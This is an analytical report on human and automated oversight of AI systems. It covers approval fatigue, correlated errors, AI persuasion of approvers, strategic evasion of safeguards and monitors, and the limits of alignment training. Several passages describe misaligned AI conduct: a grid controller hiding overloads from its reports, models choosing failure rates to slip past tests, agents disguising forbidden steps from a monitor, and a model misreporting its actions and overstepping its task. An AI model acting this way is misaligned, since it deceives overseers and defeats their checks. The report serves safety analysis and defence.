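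Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the high-risk class includes safety components in the electricity supply, and that the Act calls for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not ban fully automated operation.

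The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That date applies to a grid controller, because Annex III covers critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

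The Act covers two of Petrov's advantages, competence and authority, fairly well, but it is weaker on whether the overseer has time to decide and a reason to care. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but hardly addressing whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

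### People who approve AI agents' requests

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, with little direction from its user. Many agents ask permission before a risky step, so millions of people now act as approvers without thinking of themselves that way.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this arrangement makes people worse at oversight. The user wants the task finished but is also supposed to check that it is done safely. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anybody can read them. Requests for approval arrive constantly and are nearly always harmless, so users stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, they also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. The argument is essentially Bainbridge's, and their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites is thin, such as developers'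 accounts of their own boredom, but figures from one AI company support the claim that users stop paying attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, since a user who receives 97 safe requests in every 100 should approve 97 of them. Finding out whether users read the requests requires inserting an unsafe one and checking whether they reject it.

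Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

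Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing the requests with its classifier. The testers also had much less reason to care because none of their own code was at risk, and a developer looking after a live customer database would presumably do better. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue. Anthropic wrote in the earlier post that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The testers' results suggest that giving people a prompt and a button is far from enough to produce careful review.

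Users do push back on whole plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but a plan gives people something to think about and comes up less often than a request to run a single command. For much the same reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions for review. They also suggest planting known errors from time to time, as Anthropic's experimenters did, and giving an approver who misses them a break or more training. An employer could use the results to measure its approvers' miss rate, which few organisations that depend on human approval seem to know.

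### When both miss the same cases

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an AI too unreliable to run a laboratory could still make one safer as a second check. In the paper's example, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone.

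As with the two sensors from the same factory, the multiplication fails if something makes both go wrong together. With people and AI, a likely reason is that some hazards are simply hard to spot. Let *h* be the share of hazards so hard that both always miss them, and assume that their errors on all other hazards are independent. The person still misses 20% overall and the AI 30%, so the share that both miss is

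*h* + (0.2 − *h*)(0.3 − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

If a tenth of hazards are hard, this comes to 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.2) / 0.9, or about 12.2%, twice the figure for independent errors.

| Share of hazards that both always miss | Missed by the pair | Improvement on the person alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 14.0 |
| 5% | 8.9% | 11.1 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 7.8 |
| 15% | 15.9% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0 |

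The table assumes that the person works as carefully with the AI as without it. Radpour warns that the most dangerous case is when people defer to the AI uncritically, and the numbers support this. Out of 100 hazards, the AI misses 30. An approver who judges independently misses 6 of those. If she trusts the AI and misses 20 of them, the pair does no better than she would have alone. If she approves everything the AI has passed, they miss all 30, and adding the AI has made the laboratory more dangerous.

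In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people and an AI model get the same questions wrong. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind an overseer of AI might face, such as whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model was right 65.3% of the time. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41. In the laboratory example, that correlation would raise the share of missed hazards from 6% to about 13.5%. The 13.5% figure is only an illustration, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that both people and models find difficult.

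Their results also showed that a person was a more useful second opinion than another AI, because the errors of two different AI models had a correlation of 0.60. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong.

Those corrections became rarer once people had the AI's help. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, an AI offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, it split the question into smaller parts and filled in most of them. On questions the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind of help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. On questions the AI got right, their accuracy rose, so overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers did not show that they had assigned participants to the conditions at random, so part of the difference might come from who took part. But the drop was large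 with both kinds of help, which counts against Radpour's view that human and AI errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises.

Anthropic's counts allow a similar check on the planted commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053, and the human testers caught 6 of those. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16. Having a typical tester review what the classifier let through would therefore have cut the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Here the testers had not seen the classifier's verdict, so deference cannot explain the overlap in errors.

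An organisation that wants an independent opinion can ask the approver to write down her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This takes some time but requires no new equipment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend trying it, as do Shi and colleagues, but neither group tested it.

### Can an AI talk its approver round?

People can defer to an AI that doesn't argue for anything, and an agent that explains its requests might also persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, who had chosen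 the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's persuasive advantage over the human debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

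Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but they did not test any approvers. Their participants were volunteers who gave opinions on political questions or decided what to do with up to £1. They had no professional knowledge of the subject and no duty to refuse. Moving someone a few points on a scale is also very different from persuading an engineer to approve a dangerous switching order when she can look at the instruments. The effect on opinions had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but an approval takes effect at once, so such fading would offer little protection.

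The result gives a reason to limit how much an agent may write to its approver. Anthropic's automatic classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Nobody has shown that the same holds for people, who may need some explanation to understand a request.

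### Approving the grid controller's actions

The grid controller acts too often for anyone to approve each decision. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend leaving split-second load balancing to automatic systems with built-in safety limits. They would require human approval for slower, consequential decisions, such as reconfiguring the network or restoring power after a failure. Suppose the company follows this advice, and an engineer has ten minutes to approve any plan that routes much more power through a busy line.

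In the case of the stuck sensor, the operator has the time, skill and authority to prevent a blackout, and she wants to prevent it. But her screen shows the same false reading that the controller used, so she will probably approve the plan unless she notices that the reading has not changed all afternoon. A second sensor would be a far more reliable way to catch the fault. Once the company has one, an interlock can compare the two readings without her, and she only has to decide what to do when they disagree.

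When the controller leaves overloads out of its reports, the engineer lacks the information she needs even though all the sensors work, because she learns about the grid from the system she is checking. Her miss rate, which may be 20%, applies only to overloads she could see. She will miss nearly all of those the controller omits, however competent and conscientious she is. More time wouldn't help her, and a second approver would approve the plan too, because both would be relying on the same false report.

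The remedy is to send the line sensors' readings to the control room without passing them through the controller. This would expose the missing overloads on the first day, and it would probably cost less than another engineer on every shift. A simple program should compare the readings with the controller's reports and alert the engineer when they differ, since this is the kind of dull monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly. The engineer would then have a specific discrepancy to investigate and some evidence that did not come from the controller.

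## Why do safeguards built for chance failures weaken against a system that finds gaps?

Suppose the power company installs the program that compares the line sensors with the controller's reports. Before relying on it, the engineers test it on a million recorded and simulated discrepancies, and it misses 100, or one in 10,000. That is an excellent result the company can plan around if future discrepancies come from stuck sensors and lost messages. But the company may learn very little from the test if the discrepancies come from a controller whose training rewarded unreported overloads.

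### What a failure rate assumes

A failure rate is an average. If *f*(*x*) is how often a situation *x* comes up and *m*(*x*) is the chance that the safeguard misses it, the failure rate is the sum of *f*(*x*) × *m*(*x*) over all situations. The engineers can use that rate to predict future failures only if *f* stays roughly the same and, in particular, if situations do not become more common because the safeguard misses them. This is a safe assumption for stuck sensors, which count as chance failures because the damp that causes them does not depend on what the comparison program can detect.

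A capable system that optimises against a constraint can change *f*. Suppose the 100 missed discrepancies were all of one kind. If overloading a line benefits the system only when nobody notices, then training, or planning by the finished system, will favour that kind, and it will make up a growing share of the discrepancies the program has to catch. In the extreme case, all of them are of the kind the program misses most often, and the miss rate may be 100%. The figure from the tests overstates the protection against this strategic failure.

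Either step of this argument can fail. Some safeguards have no gap within the system's reach. If nothing the controller does can affect the relay that disconnects an overheating cable, optimisation does not make the relay less reliable. *f* also stays the same if the system cannot find a gap or has no use for one. The argument therefore gives reason to distrust engineers' figures only where a system can find a gap and is rewarded for doing so.

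### Ten thousand attempts

Repeated attempts make a barrier much more likely to fail at least once, even if the system has no skill at finding gaps. Suppose a barrier has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it is tested. If random events test it 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. If a system tries to get past it 10,000 times, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, even though the barrier is just as reliable on each attempt. A controller that makes a decision every five seconds makes 10,000 decisions in about 14 hours.

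The 63% figure still assumes that attempts are independent, so it understates the chance of success for a system that learns from its failures. If there are 10,000 possible approaches and exactly one works, a system that never repeats itself is certain to find it within 10,000 attempts. If each failure also revealed which half of the remaining approaches contained the gap, 14 attempts would be enough. Few safeguards give that much feedback, though a detailed error message gives some.

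Early detection changes the picture a great deal. Suppose the company notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and shuts the system down the first time it notices one. With a success probability of *p* per attempt and no limit on attempts, the chance that a success comes before the shutdown is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

The table uses *p* = 0.0001 and allows up to 10,000 attempts.

| Chance of noticing each failed attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds before the shutdown |
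|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |

A monitor that catches only 1 in every 100 attempts still brings the risk back down to 1%, because the system gets only about 100 attempts on average before the monitor catches it. Making the barrier ten times stronger, with no monitor, would lower the risk only to about 10%.

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did at Knight Capital. A harder problem is that *d* is also an average. If unnoticed attempts bring more reward than noticed ones, the same pressure that steers a system towards gaps in the barrier will steer it towards gaps in the monitoring.

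*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case in which a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially considers the assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1%, it would almost never pass every test, so passing them all would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

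Now suppose the assistant can choose its rate but cannot tell a test from real use. If it gains only from insecure code in real use, its best rate is about one in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, so a clean record still leaves a 27% chance that it is misaligned. Testing catches the misaligned assistant the other 63% of the time. If the assistant passes, it produces about ten pieces of insecure code, compared with the 100 expected at the fixed rate. If the assistant can recognise a test, even these benefits disappear, because it can behave perfectly until the tests are over. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that testing puts no limit on harm that the evaluator cannot recognise.

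### When the gaps line up

Adding barriers helps far more when they fail independently, as the company's spare sensors do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten barriers that each fail 10% of the time: one attack in ten billion gets through if the failures are independent, and one in ten if all the barriers fail in exactly the same conditions.

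Those figures apply to attacks that aren't chosen to get past the layers. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of harmful action, and two layers that each miss ten kinds. If the gaps in the two layers are unrelated, about one kind will get past both. When harmful actions occur by chance, the pair lets through about 1% of them, compared with 10% for a single layer. But a system that has found the shared gap can use it every time, so the pair stops almost nothing. A third unrelated layer that also misses ten kinds has a 90% chance of closing that gap, which would leave no gap for the system to find.

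An extra layer can therefore be a very good investment against strategic failure if it closes the last gap the existing layers share. A layer that leaves that gap open adds nothing, however low its average failure rate. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that research funders should often prefer a less reliable safety technique that fails under different conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

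### Lessons from counter-terrorism

Planners in the United States met this problem after the attacks of September 2001. The new Department of Homeland Security had to protect the country against hurricanes, accidents, and people who study defences before they strike. For terrorism, it adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Its formula multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by the damage it would do.

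Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism in 2010, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the threat is terrorism or a natural hazard. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker acts on what the attacker knows, which may include the analyst's own estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might skip the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, skip the bottom two as too difficult, and carry out the third. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had seen it.

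Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. The defender can prepare for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B and recommends preparing only for that plan.

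Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. The attacker uses plan B if it will work and plan A if it won't. Preparing for B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing for both saves 576,000. If the attacker couldn't do this research, preparing for both would save only 480,000, and the conventional advice to prepare for B alone would be right. The defender has the same information in both cases, so estimating their own probabilities more carefully wouldn't show them which preparation to choose.

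Past success rates can mislead too. In another invented example, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, so defences against type A seem to need the investment. But skilled attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and very few of the type B attacks. Among skilled attackers, type B succeeded 91% of the time and type A 50%. Among the rest, type B succeeded 10% of the time and type A 5%. If the defender strengthens defences against type A, attackers who switch to type B will succeed about twice as often as before. Similarly, a safeguard's clean record may mean only that no capable system has yet had a reason to test it.

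These examples show that conventional estimates can go wrong, but not how often, and they don't rule out using probabilities. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, describes a method in which the defender models the attacker's decision by assigning probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, then calculates how likely each attack is. The paper criticises standard game theory for assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic when both sides hide them. The method still requires a good deal of guesswork, but the defender is guessing about the attacker's decision instead of treating the next attack as a random event.

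### Concentrate or spread?

The kind of failure also changes where the money should go. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a protection budget between sites under each kind of risk, assuming that each unit of spending at a site has the same effect as the last. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect when failures happen by chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site when facing a strategic adversary. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

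An example with two substations shows the difference. A company has £10 million to spend on them, and one of the two will fail. A failure at North would cost £100 million, and each £1 million spent there reduces that loss by £8 million. A failure at South would cost £80 million, and each £1 million spent there reduces that loss by only £2 million.

If chance decides where a failure happens, with even odds, each £1 million spent at North lowers the average loss by £4 million, compared with a £1 million reduction for the same spending at South. The company should therefore spend its whole budget at North. A failure there would then cost £20 million and a failure at South £80 million, for an average of £50 million. But a strategic failure would happen at South and cost the full £80 million. To limit that loss, the company should equalise the two losses by spending £4 million at North and £6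 million at South. Either failure would then cost £68 million.

| Spending at North and South | Average loss if chance decides | Loss if the failure finds the worse site |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million and £0 | £50 million | £80 million |
| £5.6 million and £4.4 million (in proportion to the unprotected loss) | £63 million | £71 million |
| £4 million and £6 million | £68 million | £68 million |

The strategic plan spends more than half the money on South, even though money does only a quarter as much good there. An auditor who assumed chance failures would call this waste. If the failure is random, the plan costs the company £18 million on average, so it is a poor choice for anyone confident that only the equipment can go wrong.

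Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied a planner who does not know whether an attacker will be strategic. They used data for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. Planning for a strategic attacker gave lower expected losses unless the probability of a non-strategic one was above about 73% in their main cases, or 58% when they varied the budget. Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that this threshold can fall below 50% in extreme cases. In the substation example it is only 40%, because the strategic plan gives up so much at North. Their result supports planning for a strategic attacker, but the threshold has to be calculated from the possible losses in each case.

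### How a defence changes the effort against it

So far the attacker has chosen only where to strike. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker also choose how hard to try. In one of their examples, the probability that an attack succeeds is

*a* / (10(*a* + *d* + *c*)),

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's investment and *c* is the security the target already had. The attacker gains *u* from a success and pays one unit for each unit of effort. The best level of effort for the attacker is

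*a* = √(*u*(*d* + *c*)/10) − (*d* + *c*),

or zero if that is negative. The table works this out for *u* = 500 and *c* = 1, and compares the result with what a planner would predict by assuming that effort stays at its original level.

| Defensive investment | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success | Predicted chance if effort stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 11.3 | 6.5% | 5.0% |
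| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

At first, the attacker responds to more defence with more effort, which makes up for part of the lost chance of success. Raising the investment from 0 to 11.5 lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points, while a planner who ignored this response would expect 5.3. Above 11.5, the attacker's effort starts to fall. At 49 the attack is no longer worth any effort, and the same planner would underrate the defence. In this example, more investment never raises the risk, but it lowers the risk by less than expected in the range where many budgets might stop.

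Zhuang and Bier say their model is meant for qualitative insights, so the percentages matter less than the pattern. They find that protecting targets individually becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, because the attacker can move to a less defended one. This finding does not apply to measures that protect every target at once, such as intelligence or border security. For an AI system with many possible ways around its constraints, the equivalent would be monitoring that covers all of them rather than a separate safeguard for each.

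### Does the comparison with terrorists hold?

A failure can be strategic without hostility or intention. Terrorists set out to do harm, but a misaligned AI need not be hostile to anyone, and a blackout would not help the grid controller. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that have come to resemble crops. Farmers pulled up the plants they recognised as weeds, so the ones that looked like the crop survived and multiplied. The farmers were selecting for weeds that their inspection missed, even though the weeds did not plan to deceive anybody.

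Training can also turn a rare failure into the normal one by giving it a small, steady advantage. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the behaviours a system tries exploits a gap, and that each round of training makes the exploiting behaviours 10% more common relative to the others. After 97 rounds, they are the majority. The number is only an illustration, because real training adjusts a single network and does not breed a population.

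In other ways, the comparison with terrorism may overstate the danger from an AI. A terrorist looks for the site where an attack does the most damage, whereas a misaligned AI exploits whichever gap best serves its learned goal, and doing so may cause little harm. The grid company also wrote the controller's scoring rule, so it can predict that the controller will have the strongest incentive to hide overloads on lines that carry power from the cheapest generators. Counter-terrorism agencies seldom know this much about an opponent's motives. The company can also restrict what the controller learns about the safeguards, and in Brown and Cox's example the attacker's access to information determined the best defence.

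Deterrence may not carry over to AI systems. The attacker in Zhuang and Bier's model gives up because attacking takes effort. An AI system that can try again with almost no effort has no such reason to stop, unless a failed attempt lowers its score or leads to a shutdown.

It also matters whether the safeguard was used in training. If the engineers add the comparison program only after training, the controller has had no chance to adapt to the program's gaps. The tested failure rate may then stay fairly accurate, as long as the controller cannot work out the gaps for itself. If the engineers instead use the program's alerts to penalise the controller during training, they may get an honest controller, or one that hides overloads in the one way the program misses. Kovařík and colleagues raise the same concern about training an AI against a tool that detects deceptive reasoning. A company that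 wants to rely on a detector should probably keep at least one that it never trains against.

### Is deception an engineering problem?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried about this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one" that developers can work on before release and throughout deployment. They argue that defenders have many advantages. Defenders can examine the inside of the system and put several layers of defence around it, many of them outside the AI, such as better-protected infrastructure. They also argue that progress in AI improves both deception and its detection.

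They also argue that nobody would let an AI make consequential decisions until it had proved reliable in less critical work. This is a good answer to fears about an AI that takes instructions too literally. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. But the argument is weaker against a system that behaves differently when the stakes are higher. Its good record in minor jobs would be like the coding assistant's 1,000 clean tests, which are strong evidence about a fixed failure rate but much weaker evidence about strategic failures.

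A stronger point is that developers can look inside an AI and rerun it from the same starting point to see what it does, which no government can do with a terrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the value of this advantage depends on how the system is designed and how much developers invest in interpretability. Kovařík and colleagues are more cautious, expecting that an advanced AI might also behave in ways that make such inspection less informative, though they think inspection may be harder to fool than an ordinary benchmark.

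There isn't enough evidence to tell whether AI will help detection more than it helps deception. Safeguards outside the AI should help because they are less likely to share its gaps. For example, a relay on a power line works the same way whether or not the controller is honest.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right to compare the problem to computer security. Security engineers assume that somebody will look for a flaw, so they try to find it first. They do not usually trust a system because it passed a million random tests. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to search open-source software for faults. If deception is an engineering problem, it belongs to this kind of engineering, where an average failure rate has little value. The power company would learn more about its comparison program by paying a team to search for discrepancies it misses than by running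 another million random tests. The team might find a kind of discrepancy that gets through every time, whereas the tests would mostly confirm the figure of one in 10,000.

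## What does alignment research reduce, and how far can it be relied on?

Alignment research tries to change the grid controller's goals, whereas a relay that disconnects an overheating line limits the damage the controller can do whatever its goals are. If alignment research succeeds, the controller has no reason to exploit a gap in the company's safeguards, so the gap matters much less. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

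A model's tendencies are harder to check than a relay, though. An engineer can overload a test cable and watch the relay open, but developers mostly have to infer tendencies from how the model behaves in the situations they think to try.

The controller that hides overloads has a fairly obvious fix. It lost points only for overloads it reported, but a simulator records the true load on every line, so the developers could penalise actual overloads instead. The controller would then gain nothing by leaving them out of its reports. Alignment is much harder when no simulator can provide the right answer, such as when an AI proposes a plan for restoring power after a storm and somebody has to judge whether it is good.

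### How training on feedback works

Developers of language models usually handle such cases with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has learned to predict text, which knows a great deal but behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. People then compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

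1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. A lead of one point means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the original model, over many rounds, so that it produces answers with higher scores.

At every stage, this procedure measures whether a rater liked an answer, not whether the answer is true or safe. A rater who can't tell that an answer is false or unsafe may still like it.

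Suppose raters score a report 6 out of 10 when it honestly discloses an overload. A report that leaves the overload out gets 10 if the rater doesn't notice and 0 if she does. If she notices with probability *q*, concealment averages 10(1 − *q*) points, so honesty scores higher only if she catches more than 40% of omissions. If she catches 30%, concealment averages 7 points and training will favour it, even though she gave it zero every time she saw it. Better raters help, but they have to be better at every kind of omission. If they catch half of all omissions but only a tenth of one kind, that kind still averages 9 points.

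Raters probably become less likely to notice problems as models take on work that people find hard to check. Developers can instead have another AI do the rating, guided by a written set of principles. This makes feedback cheaper and more plentiful, but the rater and the model it trains may have the same blind spots, especially if developers built both from the same starting point.

A more troubling possibility is that a model behaves well during training so that its developers don't change it, then behaves differently afterwards. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Several standard alignment techniques together failed to remove the backdoor. Because the experimenters planted the fault themselves, the result is weak evidence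 of how often such faults arise naturally. But it does show that a model can behave well after alignment training and still have a bad tendency that the training didn't remove.

### An attempt to repair ten failures

There is nevertheless good evidence that developers can reduce specific bad tendencies once they know how to measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception (lying under pressure), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power-seeking, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to repair much smaller models, with about two to seven billion parameters.

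Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature and proposed a training method. Once a monitoring model approved its code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. It then saw what the other agents had found and tried again. The rules forbade agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using the benchmarks' test data. A separate evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

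On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

For instance, if a model was honest in 60% of cases and training raised that to 94%, the method closed 85% of the gap to 100% (0.34 / 0.40). Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in conversations simulated by Petri, a tool that puts a model in tempting situations to see whether it misbehaves. When the agents had only one benchmark to work towards, their methods did not generalise.

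Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well the method works.

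An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the cost of chips. The human researchers received $150 an hour. If these prices hold, repairing a failure that already has good benchmarks will soon be a minor expense, and a funder may get more from paying people to find and measure failures that lack such benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents built training data that mimicked the benchmark, and some described a forbidden step in a way meant to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The rate is low, but the agents often stated their intentions in reasoning that the monitor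 could read. Cheating would be harder to detect in an agent that tried harder to hide it.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%, which still left more than a quarter of the gap open. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve scores on the Petri audit used to measure these results, which probably inflated its own.

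Nobody has tested whether these repairs survive further training on other tasks, and developers keep training their models to make them more capable. The method also can't be used on failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic encountered this problem in practice. After a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for the behaviours involved. It also found that biased reasoning, which contributed to the incident, has become less common across its released models over time, and it hypothesises that newer training environments caused the improvement.

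### The model OpenAI did not release

A developer's new model can also behave worse than its predecessor. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also relied on external tools when that was unsafe. The press accounts give no rates for these behaviours, so it is hard to say how much worse the model was.

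Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what the company calls laziness, a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. A model that keeps going is more useful, but it may keep going when it should stop and ask.

Tests found a problem with OpenAI's new model before release, and the company gave up a product launch over it, which is encouraging. The result is less encouraging about alignment training, because the new model came out worse than the old one even though OpenAI presumably gave it at least as much of that training. A funder should therefore think of alignment as something developers have to redo and recheck with every model.

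In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect, so the drop in flags may partly reflect undetected misbehaviour.

OpenAI meant to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. It then resumed training its most capable systems, after a pause prompted by a separate incident, and cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

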